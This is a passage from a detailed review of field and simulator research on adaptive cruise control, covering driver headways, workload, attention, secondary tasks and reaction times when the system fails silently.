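Two later field tests combined ACC with a forward collision warning, which makes it harder to tell what ACC contributed. One was the US test, ACAS, in which Najm and colleagues found fewer conflicts. General Motors led the test, and NHTSA published the report. Ordinary drivers from southeast Michigan drove 11 Buick LeSabres over 12 months.

The European test, euroFOT, began in 2008 and involved more than 900 cars and trucks from several manufacturers, with ordinary drivers in real traffic. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive cruise control and forward collision warning systems can reduce harsh braking* (2014) reports that the two systems together can cut harsh braking by 67%. This agrees with the lower frequency of hard braking in Michigan. Part of the reduction may be due to the warnings rather than ACC, because a driver who gets a warning may brake earlier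 and more gently.

Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2020) report in *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions* that headways were also longer with ACC on in both tests. They add that the traffic in which people choose to use ACC might explain this.

Researchers have paid less attention to lane changes. Varotto and colleagues cite another road experiment in which people using ACC spent more time in the middle and left lanes, and moved over early to avoid getting caught behind slower vehicles. The Michigan drivers also had a reason to move over early, because their ACC tended to slow the car just as they pulled out to overtake and then took a long time to regain speed. They asked for stronger acceleration for passing more often than any other improvement. Moving over early may avoid a conflict with the car ahead, but it can also mean more time in the fast lane.

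### Why the simulator and the road disagree

Whether ACC shortens or lengthens the gap depends on how closely the driver would have followed without it. The Michigan system could not be set below 1.0 s, and drivers most often kept 0.8 s when driving manually, so ACC was bound to lengthen many of their gaps. People may leave far more room in simulators. Drivers in a German simulator followed at 2.7 s on average before they had used any automation, so even a 1.5 s setting would cut their gap by almost half.

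Simulator experiments often require people to follow another car. Louw and colleagues told participants to stay behind the car ahead and excluded three from the analysis because they did not. On the road in Michigan, 49 of the 108 drivers never followed the same car for a minute while driving manually above 55 mph. Many people apparently avoid following for long if they can, so a simulator that makes them do it measures something they rarely do in their own cars.

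The road results also depend on when drivers chose to use ACC. The Michigan drivers used it for 77% of their miles above 65 mph, but tended to drive manually when traffic was demanding and other drivers were competing for gaps. Manual driving therefore includes more of the situations in which headways are short and braking is frequent, which must explain some of the difference between the two columns of the first table above. This selection cannot explain all of the difference, because ACC would not settle at a headway below 1.0 s in any traffic.

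Drivers' inexperience with ACC may also explain the conflicting results. In the doctoral thesis *Driver's behavioural adaptation to the use of Advanced Cruise Control (ACC)*, Bianchi Piccinini (2014) noted that earlier studies contradicted one another on speed and headway, and that most had tested people who had never driven with ACC. Louw and colleagues cite later work with experienced users, who kept longer headways and drove more slowly, and an experiment in which ACC changed neither speed nor headway.

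Of the 108 Michigan drivers, 91 were comfortable with ACC within a day. Those who had a car for five weeks used ACC about as much in their last week as in earlier ones. However, they reported slightly more often than the two-week drivers that they did not understand what the system was doing, perhaps because they had met more unusual situations or had tried it in harder traffic. Five weeks is still a short time compared with years of owning a car.

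The simulator finding concerns the minimum headway and the road finding mostly concerns the usual headway, so both can be true of the same driver. ACC keeps a longer gap most of the time, but the driver lets it shrink further before intervening. Both kinds of study found harder braking, and in the Michigan data drivers sometimes waited until half the gap was gone. In the crash-rate formula, longer gaps mean fewer hazards, but late braking could raise the miss rate for those that remain.

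### When the driver takes over again

ACC can also affect driving after it is off. Varotto and colleagues studied the first seconds after drivers took back control, using a BMW whose ACC worked down to a standstill and could brake at up to 3 m/s² (about 0.3 g). Twenty-three BMW employees each drove it for 35.5 km on a motorway around Munich during rush hour, using ACC when they thought it appropriate. In total, they switched it off 119 times, usually by braking, and overrode it 207 times by pressing the accelerator.

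| Traffic | Speed after switching ACC off | Speed after overriding it with the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 126 to 105 km/h in 8 s | 115 to 119 km/h in 5 s |
| Medium | 102 to 83 km/h in 9 s | 98 to 99 km/h in 3 s |
| Dense | 44 to 34 km/h in 4 s | 37 to 45 km/h in 5 s |

After drivers switched ACC off, the gap to the car ahead also shrank, from 49 to 41 m within a second in light traffic and from 23 to 18 m within two seconds in dense traffic. Varotto and colleagues suggest that drivers slowed down to make a difficult situation feel less risky. Drivers typically switched ACC off when they were catching up with a slower car or preparing to leave the motorway.

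It is hard to separate an effect of ACC from the reason for switching it off, because someone who brakes to turn ACC off has already decided to slow down. Varotto and colleagues therefore compared how individual drivers responded to a slower car just after switching ACC off and later in manual driving, at similar distances and closing speeds. One driver slowed at an average of 1.15 m/s² just after switching ACC off and 0.18 m/s² in later manual driving. Another slowed at 0.72 and 0.20 m/s². Most drivers showed the same pattern. It fits the Michigan finding that drivers brake harder when they intervene, although the comparisons for these two drivers rest on only 17 and 7 one-second observations in each condition. Drivers may also have known something that distance and closing speed do not capture, such as that the car ahead was about to turn off the road.

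Automation may also change the gap drivers keep for some time after they take back control. Louw and colleagues tested this in a simulator with a car that also steered itself. It followed another car at either 0.5 or 1.5 s. Half the participants were free to look around, and the other half played a game on a touch screen. After the automation, drivers in both groups kept shorter headways than in a manual drive at the start. The reduction was greater after the 0.5 s setting, and greater when a car was ahead at the moment they took over. Playing the game made no apparent difference.

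The manual drive always came first, so drivers might have followed more closely later because they were getting used to the simulator. That would not explain why the shorter gap had a larger effect, since Louw and colleagues varied the order of the two gap settings. The participants did not seem to notice that their driving had changed. They said they preferred the longer gap while the automation was driving.

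The German simulator drivers who had started out at a headway of 2.7 s spent 33 km in an automated convoy with only 0.3 s between the cars, about 8 m at 100 km/h. When they drove manually again, their average headway was 2.1 s, and some drivers went as low as 0.5 s. Drivers in a control group who drove manually throughout did not shorten their headway, which counts against fatigue or familiarity as the cause. Over the first 10 km or so after leaving the convoy, the convoy drivers returned to about the headway they had kept just before joining it.

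Apart from the 1.5 s condition, these experiments used headways far shorter than the 1.0 s minimum on the Michigan cars and the Munich BMW. If people get used to whatever gap the car keeps, ACC on a 2 s setting might get habitual tailgaters used to leaving more room. Drivers followed more closely even after the 1.5 s condition, which is a reason to doubt this, but they were in a simulated town at up to 40 mph, not on a motorway, where many people already follow at less than a second.

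## Workload, attention and other tasks while using ACC

ACC relieves drivers of judging the gap and working the pedals, which may leave them with attention to spare. Drivers who use that attention to watch the road may notice a pedestrian or a merging car sooner than they would unaided, but those who use it to look at a phone may miss more of the hazards that ACC does not cover. Emergency braking has little effect on these comparisons because it acts only at the last moment.

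### How researchers measure workload and awareness

Most studies measure workload with a questionnaire that drivers fill in after the drive. The NASA Task Load Index has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Researchers usually average them into one score from 0 to 100%. The Rating Scale Mental Effort measures only effort.

Drivers give one workload rating for a whole drive, so a few frightening seconds may barely affect it. An average score can also hide changes in opposite directions. In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016), simulated cars needed the driver's help about every three minutes. Automatic speed control reduced effort and physical demand, but people found it more frustrating than driving manually. Physical demand is also bound to fall when the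 driver's foot is off the pedals, so a lower total doesn't necessarily mean that the driver has less to think about.

Researchers can measure drivers' spare capacity by giving them a second task. The driver solves small puzzles on a screen when there is time, such as comparing two figures, and a higher score suggests that driving is taking up less attention. But these puzzles also require drivers to look away from the road. In one simulator experiment that de Winter and colleagues reviewed, drivers instead listened to statements over a hands-free phone and judged whether they made sense. They got 67.0 right with ACC and 67.3 without it. Other tasks that drivers could do without looking away also showed little or no effect of ACC. The on-screen puzzles may therefore mostly measure how long drivers feel able to look away from the road. However, few researchers have used non-visual tasks, and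 their experiments may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

Other researchers measure how quickly drivers press a button when a light or a shape appears. Drivers using ACC are usually a little faster. In one experiment, 29 drivers took 0.51 s with ACC and 0.60 s without it, and missed 11% of the lights instead of 26%. They all drove without ACC first, so practice may explain some of the gain. Drivers in these tests are also told to expect the signal, so the method doesn't measure how well they notice something unexpected, such as a child running into the road.

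Bodily signs such as heart rate can track workload during the drive, but the effects are small. In another simulator experiment, drivers' heart rates were 1.7 beats per minute lower with ACC. Heart rate also fell by 3.1 beats per minute between the first and second halves of the experiment, whether or not drivers were using ACC, presumably because they were getting used to the experiment.

Situation awareness means knowing what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. To test it, experimenters freeze the simulator, blank the screens and ask the driver about nearby objects and possible conflicts. They then compare the answers with what was there. However, this test relies on memory, and a driver may respond properly to a car and forget it a moment later. Drivers who expect questions may also watch the traffic more closely than they would on an ordinary trip. Some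 researchers ask drivers to rate their own awareness, but people cannot report what they failed to notice.

### The 2014 review

De Winter and his co-authors searched Google Scholar and several other databases for experiments comparing manual driving, ACC and cars that also steered. They calculated average workload only from the two questionnaires described above. They also required that drivers had used the automation for at least 75% of the time, since long stretches of manual driving would have diluted the ratings. They excluded studies with incomplete figures, including those that reported only statistically significant results. This left 37 studies with 1,049 participants, of which 32 studies had questionnaire scores and 12 had scores on a self-paced task on an in-car screen.

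| Average across studies | Manual driving | ACC | ACC and automatic steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload | 43.5% | 38.6% | 22.7% |
| Same, weighted by number of participants | 42.9% | 38.9% | 23.7% |
| On-screen tasks completed, relative to manual driving | 100% | 112% | 261% |
| Same, weighted by number of participants | 100% | 111% | 252% |

The last column is broader than partial automation because it covers any car that controlled speed and steering together, including cars whose drivers did not have to watch the road all the time.

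Drivers reported less workload with ACC than without it in 22 of 24 studies, and completed more on-screen tasks in 9 of 10. When the car also steered, workload was lower than in manual driving in every study that compared the two, and drivers completed more on-screen tasks in every study that made that comparison.

The sizes of these differences are less certain, partly because most studies tested only some of the conditions, so each average covers a different set of experiments. The review lists each study's scores, which allows a fairer comparison within studies. In the 24 studies that tested both manual driving and ACC, workload was on average about 7 points lower with ACC. In the 15 that compared manual driving with ACC plus automatic steering, it was about 25 points lower with the automation. But six of those 15 were experiments by Mark Young and Neville Stanton, in which workload fell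 by 35 to 55 points. In the other nine, it fell by an average of 10 points. Automatic steering does seem to reduce workload more than ACC alone, but the estimate of how much more depends heavily on Young and Stanton's experiments.

Stanton, Young and their co-workers also ran eight of the ten experiments on ACC and on-screen tasks. In one of the eight, drivers completed 41% more tasks with ACC, but all of them had driven manually first, and Young and Stanton later attributed the gain to practice. Without that experiment, the average for ACC drops from 112% to 109%.

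Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators; only three of the 37 studies used real vehicles. Experiments that compared matched simulator and real driving found higher workload in real cars. But commuters in a road study reported a workload of 34% when driving manually and only 14% with ACC, possibly because they knew the route. Simulator results could therefore understate how much ACC reduces workload on a familiar road. The commuter study is not in the averages because it used a different scale.

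The experiments were also short, with total driving time, including training, averaging one hour and never exceeding three. They provide little evidence about long trips or about people who have owned cars with ACC for years. In one simulator experiment, people who had used ACC before reported half as much workload as people who had not.

The averages count every study equally, whether it had ten people or fifty, but weighting the studies by size barely changed the results. The order of the drives matters more, because the largest fall in workload with ACC, 24 points, came from an experiment in which everyone drove manually first, and another questionnaire study had the same flaw. Without these two, the average fall within studies is 6 points instead of 7, so a small reduction in felt workload is well supported.

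### When ACC frees attention

Some early experiments found that ACC reduced workload and others found no effect. Young and Stanton (2004), in *Taking the load off*, tested two possible reasons for the difference. One was that steering takes so much attention that it hides any reduction in workload from ACC. The other was that many experimenters had told drivers to follow a car at a constant speed, a task in which ACC does little more than conventional cruise control.

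They ran two experiments in a simulator built from the front half of a Ford Orion, each with 12 licensed drivers. Everyone drove for ten minutes manually, ten with ACC, ten with automatic steering and ten with both, in varying order. Drivers could compare figures on a screen when they felt they had time. In one experiment, the road was straight, so steering took little effort, and the car ahead held a steady 70 mph. In the other, the road had bends, and the car ahead braked to about 30 mph before returning to 70, at unpredictable intervals of 14 to 54 seconds.

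The review gives the average scores:

| | Manual driving | ACC | ACC and automatic steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady car ahead: self-rated workload | 54% | 42% | 12% |
| Steady car ahead: puzzles solved | 129 | 137 | 201 |
| Braking car ahead: self-rated workload | 61% | 47% | 12% |
| Braking car ahead: puzzles solved | 125 | 147 | 224 |

Behind the steady car, drivers solved 6% more puzzles with ACC, a difference that could easily be chance. Behind the braking car, they solved 17% more, which was statistically significant. Young and Stanton concluded that experienced drivers hold a constant speed without thinking about it, so ACC frees no attention there. Matching the speed of a car that keeps braking takes deliberate attention, which ACC can free.

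This result applies to spare capacity, but self-rated workload fell significantly in both experiments, by nearly the same amount. On a quiet road, ACC may therefore make driving feel easier without leaving the driver any more able to do something else. Drivers who trust that feeling could take on a second task without having any extra attention for it.

Each of the two experiments had only 12 drivers, and Young and Stanton did not test whether the effect of ACC differed between the experiments, so 6% and 17% may be two noisy estimates of the same gain. The car ahead also braked about fifteen times in ten minutes, which is more like congestion than a normal motorway drive. But if the difference is real, ACC frees the most attention in traffic that keeps changing speed, where looking away is also most dangerous.

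Drivers did not put their spare attention into steering. They left their lane about as often with ACC as without it, even behind the braking car. Young and Stanton suggest that drivers may already have been steering as well as they could, or that they put less effort into steering to keep their workload steady.

### Does ACC make drivers more aware of the road?

Experiments disagree about whether ACC raises or lowers situation awareness. Ma and Kaber (2005), in *Situation awareness and workload in driving while using adaptive cruise control*, had 18 people follow a car in a simulator as it changed speed and position. Everyone drove with and without ACC, and half of them also had to answer phone calls. The experimenters froze the simulation and asked about the driving situation. Drivers scored 83% with ACC and 68% without it, and they rated their workload lower with ACC. Phone calls reduced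 awareness and increased workload. Ma (2006), in *The Effects of In-vehicle Automation and Reliability on Driver Situation Awareness*, repeated the comparison with 20 drivers on a simulated freeway, who scored 77% with ACC and 52% without it.

Stanton and Young (2005), in *Driver behaviour with adaptive cruise control*, found lower situation awareness with ACC, also in a simulator. They used a questionnaire called the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, in which drivers rate their own understanding of the situation, the demands it makes on their attention and the attention they supply. The usual score is

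awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

Ma and Kaber's freeze test measured what drivers knew, whereas Stanton and Young measured how drivers judged their own attention and understanding, so both results could be correct. A driver who relaxes with ACC and reports supplying less attention gets a lower awareness score from Stanton and Young's method unless the rated demand falls just as much. This happens even if the driver could have answered every question about the traffic. The freeze test is a more direct way to predict missed hazards, but drivers who know that questions are coming have a reason to give their spare attention to the road.

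de Winter and colleagues explain the mixed results by where the spare attention goes. Drivers who have been told to look for things in the road, or who want to, become more aware with automation than without it. Drivers who turn to something else become less aware. This explanation was not designed to cover Stanton and Young's result, because the review excluded self-ratings of awareness.

The evidence suggests more strongly that ACC frees drivers' attention for the road than that it draws attention away. In one simulator experiment, drivers detected an average of 33.6 of 56 pedestrians stepping into the road with ACC, and 31.3 without it. The faster reactions to lights also support this. But another experiment found no significant difference in freeze test results. In a third, 10 of 15 drivers using ACC remembered at least one of four traffic signs, compared with 14 of 15 driving manually.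 If ACC had no effect, a difference that large would still arise by chance about one time in six.

Evidence that other tasks make drivers less aware comes mostly from cars that steer as well as control their speed. Six people given visual tasks spotted 63% of the sheep and police cars at the roadside when the automation was driving and 77% when they drove themselves. But military convoy drivers whose only extra task was to look for objects outside spotted more of them in an automated vehicle (47%) than when driving manually (39%). The nearest evidence for ACC alone is Rudin-Brown and Parker's track test, in which drivers using ACC completed about 13% more of an on-screen search task and responded later to the brake lights ahead.

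A proper test would have the same people drive with and without ACC, both while watching the road and while doing another task, to see whether ACC improves awareness in the first case and worsens it in the second. Ma and Kaber's design came close, but their other task was a phone call, which leaves the eyes free. The explanation also assumes that attention is a fixed supply, so any attention ACC saves can be used for something else. Young and Stanton have argued elsewhere that the supply shrinks when a task demands little. If so, some of the attention that ACC saves would not be available for the road, even if the driver were motivated to use it there.

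### Other tasks on real roads

Drivers on the road choose what to do with their spare attention, whereas in an experiment the researcher largely decides for them. ACC limits drivers' choice somewhat because they still have to steer. In one simulator study, drivers used a DVD player 2.6% of the time when driving manually, 4.0% with ACC, and 32.5% when the car also steered. Radio use rose from 41% to 68% with ACC, which suggests that people prefer distractions that leave their eyes free. The comparison is limited because the manual drive always came first and only 25 people used ACC.

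The two later field tests, euroFOT in Europe and ACAS in Michigan, had conflicting results. euroFOT's *SP6 D6.4 Final results* (Malta, Ljung Aust and colleagues, 2012) reports that car drivers using ACC with a forward collision warning were three times as likely to be doing a visual secondary task in normal driving, such as reading a map or looking at a passenger or an object in the car. The result comes from 416 events that analysts coded from video. Truck drivers showed no such effect.

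For the ACAS test, Sayer, Mefford and colleagues (2005) coded 890 four-second clips of the 66 drivers, sampled every five minutes. Drivers were doing something besides driving 19% of the time, both with ACC and without it.

Part of the difference is probably due to the coders counting different activities. Malta and colleagues counted visual tasks, while the ACAS coders counted a much wider range. When the SAVE-IT research project later coded 2,914 clips from the ACAS test, the most common activities were conversation, chewing gum, grooming and using a phone. ACC is unlikely to affect some of these, such as chewing gum. If visual tasks made up 2 of the 19 percentage points and ACC tripled them to 6, the total would rise only to 23%. If the 890 clips were spread evenly over the four kinds of driving that Sayer and colleagues compared, there would be about 220 of each, and a difference between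 19% and 23% would be well within chance. The ACAS result therefore does not rule out an effect as large as the European one.

Drivers in Europe also had much longer to get used to the systems. They drove for three months without them and nine months with them (US Department of Transportation, 2014), and many owned or leased the cars. The Michigan drivers had a borrowed car with working ACC for three weeks. They talked to their passengers more once they had ACC, and Sayer and colleagues thought they were probably explaining the new system. AAA (2020) found a similar difference with cars that had both ACC and lane keeping. Drivers in their own cars did other tasks more with the systems on than in manual driving, whereas drivers who were issued a car for four weeks did not. AAA suggested that the second group were still learning and testing the systems. People who buy such a car may also be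 keener to use the systems.

As with the longer headways, part of the European increase may arise because people choose to use ACC on quiet roads, where they might look at a map anyway. The collision warning may also have contributed, if drivers felt safer looking away because they expected an alert.

In a more recent study, *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) filmed 29 people around Boston for four weeks in Volvos with ACC and partial automation. They counted tasks that need eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or adjusting the car's screen. On highways, across manual and automated driving together, these tasks took up 12 to 13% of the time in two groups of ten drivers and 23% in a group of nine. Conversation with passengers, singing and similar activities took up between 6 and 15%. The differences between these small groups are so large that a few unusual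 drivers could create or hide an effect of ACC. Reagan and colleagues also cite three earlier studies in which drivers did more other tasks with ACC than without it. Together with the European result, these studies make it more likely than not that drivers do more other tasks with ACC, though perhaps not three times as many.

The effect on safety depends on when drivers look away. Suppose unaided drivers spend 3% of their time on other visual tasks and drivers using ACC spend 9%, and that during those tasks drivers are ten times as likely to miss a hazard that ACC doesn't handle. The average miss rate for such hazards would then be about 43% higher with ACC. In the earlier invented example, a 50% rise cancelled ACC's entire safety benefit. The real effect would be smaller if drivers put the other task aside before traffic became difficult.

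euroFOT's *Final Report* (2012) describes no difference in visual tasks between driving with and without ACC during incidents, meaning dangerous situations that could have led to a crash. It takes this as a sign that drivers return their attention to the road when the situation requires it. But incidents are much rarer than normal driving, so a difference is also harder to detect. Drivers can only look up in time if they know they need to, and one cue is the slight tug of ACC slowing the car. They get no such cue when ACC fails to detect a stopped car, or when a pedestrian steps out from the side.

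### What drivers report

Interviews can reveal uses of ACC that researchers would miss if they only counted drivers' other tasks. For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone about their cars' assistance systems. Some described taking their feet off the pedals, paying less attention to their surroundings, changing the music or using a phone while ACC or conventional cruise control was on. Others reported "zoning out", gaps in memory or falling asleep.

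One driver had stopped at traffic lights with ACC on and could not remember how. Another time, the same driver had to brake quickly for a red light, wondering "why wasn't the car stopping?" There was no car ahead for ACC to stop behind. This time the driver's attention had lapsed and they had forgotten what the system does, although they could explain it well afterwards.

These accounts show that such things happen, but not how often. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios did not compare their participants with drivers without ACC, who also daydream and use phones. They recruited mainly through social media and email lists, included some people who had hardly used the systems in their cars, and asked directly about unsafe use by others. Some of the clearest remarks about sleepiness and distraction were about older, conventional cruise control rather than ACC.

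ACC could also encourage people to drive when they would otherwise have rested, which comparisons per mile can miss. In the interviews, the driver who had stopped at the lights without remembering it also reported switching ACC on when tired, because it would probably react faster, and admitted that they should not have been driving at all. euroFOT found no effect of ACC with collision warning on the amount of drowsy driving, which suggests that this is not common. But anyone who drives tired with ACC instead of stopping to rest is driving extra miles, so ACC could add to that person's risk even if it made each tired mile safer than driving it unaided.

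## How drivers respond when ACC cannot cope

When ACC cannot handle a situation, the driver has to take over, and may do so late if their attention has wandered. ACC may have reached a known limit, such as a stopped car ahead, or it may have malfunctioned, for example by speeding up towards the car in front. A malfunction without warning is called a silent failure. Researchers have staged both kinds of event, mostly in simulators, to count crashes and time drivers' reactions. These experiments measure the risk once ACC can no longer cope, which is only part of the overall risk. In those that counted crashes, AEB did not intervene for any driver, with or without ACC.

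### Crashes in staged events

*Safety effects of adaptive cruise controls in critical traffic situations* (Nilsson, 1995) compared drivers using ACC with unaided drivers in a Swedish simulator. In one event, both groups approached a stationary queue, which the ACC did not detect. De Winter and colleagues report that 4 of the 10 drivers with ACC hit the queue, as did 1 of the 10 without it. If ACC made no difference, a gap that large would still arise by chance about three times in ten.

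Everyone avoided a crash in two other events, and drivers with ACC braked slightly sooner in both. They took 1.11 s to brake when a vehicle suddenly pulled out, compared with 1.17 s for unaided drivers, and 1.33 s when the car ahead braked hard, compared with 1.49 s. In the hard-braking event, a sound warned drivers that ACC had reached its limit, but they had no warning of the queue.

In a 1997 experiment by Stanton, Young and McCaulder, ACC accelerated towards the car ahead without warning, and 4 of 12 drivers hit it. With only 12 drivers, the true crash rate in this event could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. A car without ACC does not speed up by itself, so this event belongs with the hazards that the system creates, the last term in the crash-rate formula.

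The review by de Winter and colleagues also covers a 2001 experiment by Stanton's group, in which more drivers with ACC than without it hit a car that braked hard. However, the review gives the counts as 4 and 17 out of 20, in an order that assigns the 17 crashes to the drivers without ACC. The counts are probably reversed, but they are too doubtful to rely on.

Nilsson, Strand and colleagues (2013), led by a different Nilsson, compared four silent failures in *Driver performance in the presence of adaptive cruise control related failures*. In a moving simulator, 48 people followed another car at a headway of 2 s and up to 110 km/h. Each person experienced two of the failures, and before each one drove through the same situation with ACC working properly. In two of the failures, the car ahead braked at 0.4 g to a stop, and ACC either did not brake or braked too weakly.

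| | Car speeds up by itself | ACC does not brake | ACC brakes too weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to impact if the driver does nothing | 10 s | about 5 s | 8–9 s |
| Drivers counted | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| Avoided a crash by changing lane | 14 | 16 | 10 |
| Avoided a crash by slowing down | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Collided | 0 | 3 (14%) | 9 (43%) |
| Average impact speed | – | 82 km/h | 36 km/h |

Nobody crashed when the car sped up by itself, unlike in the 1997 experiment, perhaps because it gained speed at only about 0.1 g. This result looks slightly better than it should because the table leaves out another three drivers, who braked or steered so hard that the simulator shut down.

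Weak braking led to three times as many crashes as no braking, even though it gave drivers longer to act. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Nilsson and colleagues believe drivers felt the car slowing, assumed ACC was handling the situation, and realised too late that it was not.

However, the crashes after weak braking were much less violent. Their average speed was 36 km/h, compared with 82 km/h when the system did not brake at all, so a typical crash had about a fifth of the energy. Averaged over all the drivers who faced each failure, whether or not they crashed, weak braking led to about 40% less crash energy than no braking.

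This complicates the common design advice, also given by Bainbridge, that automation should fail obviously. A failure is easier to notice when the ACC switches off completely, but if the driver misses it, the car continues at full speed. Nilsson and colleagues concluded that it would be safest for the car to alert the driver while braking as hard as it still can.

Most drivers who avoided a crash did so by changing lane. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that drivers expect ACC to control speed and see steering as their own task, so they steer first. They also describe a Korean simulator study by Park, Sung and Lee (2006), in which 85% of drivers steered and 50% braked after ACC failed to slow down, and 30% crashed. Changing lane works well if the next lane is empty. In the Swedish simulator, a car passed only about every two minutes, so the crash rates found there may be too low for busy roads.

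### Slower reactions

Drivers usually react later with ACC than without it. Rudin-Brown and Parker tested 18 drivers on a track and timed their reactions to the brake lights of the car ahead. Lee and others (2007) tested 20 people in a simulator where ACC's brakes failed just as the car ahead slowed. Kassner and others (2011) had 12 people follow a car that drove through a red light. Larsson, Kircher and Hultgren (2014), in *Learning from experience*, tested how 31 drivers in a simulator reacted when another car cut in. Seppelt, Lees and Lee (2005), in *Driver Distraction and Reliance*, had 16 people follow a car through dense traffic. The lead car braked repeatedly, sometimes harder than ACC could.

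| Event | Average reaction time, unaided | Average reaction time with ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Brake lights ahead, on a test track | 2.0 s | 2.7 s |
| Car ahead slows and ACC's brakes fail | 0.81 s | 1.59 s |
| Car ahead drives through a red light | 0.82 s | 1.43 s |
| Another car cuts in | 1.34 s | 3.21 s |
| Car ahead brakes repeatedly in traffic | 2.13 s | 3.22 s |

The delay with ACC ranges from 0.6 to 1.9 s, but these figures are hard to compare because the experiments timed different responses to different events. The delay is largest for the cut-in, but some drivers did not brake at all. Its two averages therefore cover 28 and 13 drivers, and the comparison is partly between different people.

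Some experiments found no delay. Kondo and others (1999) found no significant difference between ACC and manual driving in four events that called for hard braking, though with only 11 drivers they could easily have missed a real difference. In a study by Martens and others (2008), when traffic lights turned from yellow to red, 13% of drivers with ACC ran the red light, compared with 58% of those driving manually.

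In the traffic experiment, drivers braked about 1.1 s later with ACC on, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Yet they had no collisions while using ACC, compared with eight in the manual drive. ACC had already been slowing the car, so the time to collision when drivers braked averaged 7.4 s, versus 4.4 s in manual driving.

Part of that advantage came from a longer gap. Seppelt and colleagues found that participants answering questions about restaurants while driving followed at about 1.1 s without ACC and 1.5 s with it. The eight collisions also came from about 350 braking events, whereas ACC was on for fewer events because drivers could switch it off.

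The same people also drove through heavy rain, in which the simulated sensors kept losing track of the car ahead. ACC could make up for a slow driver only while it could detect that car, and its advantage disappeared in the rain. There was one collision with ACC on and three in the manual drive, too few to show a difference, and reaction times did not differ significantly either.

### How long the driver has

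A worked example shows when a delay matters. Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 42 m apart, a headway of 1.4 s. The car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and stops after 75 m. The driver behind can brake at 8 m/s² and has 42 + 75 = 117 m to stop.

If ACC fails silently, the car covers 30 m in every second before the driver brakes, and then needs 30²/(2 × 8) = 56 m to stop. The latest moment t to start braking is given by

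30t + 56 = 117, so t = 2.0 s.

If ACC instead brakes at 3 m/s² from the start, the car has already slowed to 30 − 3t when the driver takes over, so that

30t − 1.5t² + (30 − 3t)²/16 = 117, which gives t = 4.1 s.

All five average times to brake with ACC in the table above are below 4.1 s, so if ACC brakes as hard as it can, a typical driver has time to add the remaining braking needed. But three of the five are above 2.0 s, so a driver who took that long to brake in a silent failure would crash. Someone who braked after 2.7 s, the average on the test track, would hit the other car at a closing speed of about 13 m/s.

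Most of the averages for unaided drivers are within the 2.0 s limit, but two are at or just over it. Averages also don't show the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Even when the mean is 1.59 s, some drivers probably take longer than 2 s.

If ACC brakes at only 1 m/s², the time the driver has to react rises only slightly, from 2.0 to 2.4 s. A driver who is reassured by the braking and waits another half second is worse off than if ACC had done nothing, which fits the high number of crashes in the Swedish experiment.

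The example gives the unaided driver the same 42 m gap, as many experiments do. But people driving manually on the road in Michigan most often kept a headway of 0.8 s, which is 24 m at 30 m/s. With that gap, the limit falls to 1.4 s. The longer gap that ACC had kept until it failed would then give the driver an extra 0.6 s, nearly as much as the 0.7 and 0.8 s that drivers lost in two of the experiments.

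### Why drivers react late

The simplest explanation is that drivers are paying attention to something else, or to nothing much. In *Automotive automation*, Young and Stanton (1997) blamed underload, where automation gives drivers so little to do that they don't stay ready. But neither increased workload nor reduced alertness could explain the collisions with the stationary queue. Nilsson thought that the drivers expected too much of ACC, and that their usual way of reacting had become automatic.

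Drivers who are watching the road may also be waiting for the system to act. In the fourth failure that Nilsson and colleagues staged, ACC exceeded its 110 km/h limit and followed another car up to 150 km/h. Eight of 22 drivers did nothing for 30 s, and the others took 15 s on average to respond. This was not an emergency, and the drivers could see their speed rising. Rudin-Brown and Parker also staged a failure, in which ACC lost track of the car ahead. Every driver handled it, but the average headway had fallen to 0.6 s by the time they responded.

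When ACC fails silently, drivers also don't feel the slight tug of it slowing the car, which many of the Michigan drivers relied on as a cue.

Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures*, turned two of these explanations into mathematical models. Both start from looming, the way a car's image grows as one gets closer to it. The angle that the car ahead fills in the driver's view, divided by the rate at which that angle is growing, is roughly the time to collision. Drivers can therefore sense how urgent a situation is without working out distances or speeds. Looming is the inverse of this time:

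looming = closing speed / gap.

The models assume that evidence for braking, A, builds up in the driver's mind:

rate of change of A = k × (looming seen − looming expected) − m + noise.

The driver brakes when A reaches 1. The gain k sets the weight of unexpected looming, and m is all other evidence for or against braking. An unaided driver expects no looming, so all looming counts as unexpected.

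In the looming prediction model, the driver using ACC expects the looming that would occur if the system were braking properly, and responds only to looming beyond that. In the lower gain model, monitoring makes the driver less aroused, so k falls and the same looming has less effect.

Without m and the noise, which are small on average, the equation has a simple solution. For a driver who expects no looming,

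A = k × ln(starting gap / current gap).

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues fitted the models to simulator data and obtained k = 4.8 for driving without ACC, which means the driver brakes when the gap has shrunk by 19%. In the lower gain model, k drops to 1.6 with ACC, so the driver waits until the gap has shrunk by 46%. In the looming prediction model, k stays at 4.8, and the driver brakes when the gap is 19% shorter than a working ACC would have kept it.

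In the example with a 42 m gap, this gives the following times after the car ahead starts to brake, if the driver expects ACC to brake at 3 m/s² and it does nothing:

| Driver | Starts to brake | Latest safe moment |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 1.6 s | 2.0 s |
| With ACC, looming prediction model | 2.1 s | 2.0 s |
| With ACC, lower gain model | 2.6 s | 2.0 s |

In both models, the driver with ACC responds too late, though only just in the looming prediction model. The example involves harder braking and a shorter gap than the experiment behind the models, so the figures are only a rough guide.

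That experiment had 49 drivers, none of whom used ACC in their own car. They followed a van at 100 km/h for about 25 minutes with conventional cruise control, and then for about as long with ACC at a headway of 2.5 s. The van braked six times in each drive, and ACC failed silently the third and sixth times. Drivers reacted significantly later to these failures than to the same braking with conventional cruise control, and in both drives they reacted sooner when the van braked harder. Because the ACC drive always came second, practice should have made drivers faster in it, though they may also have been tired.

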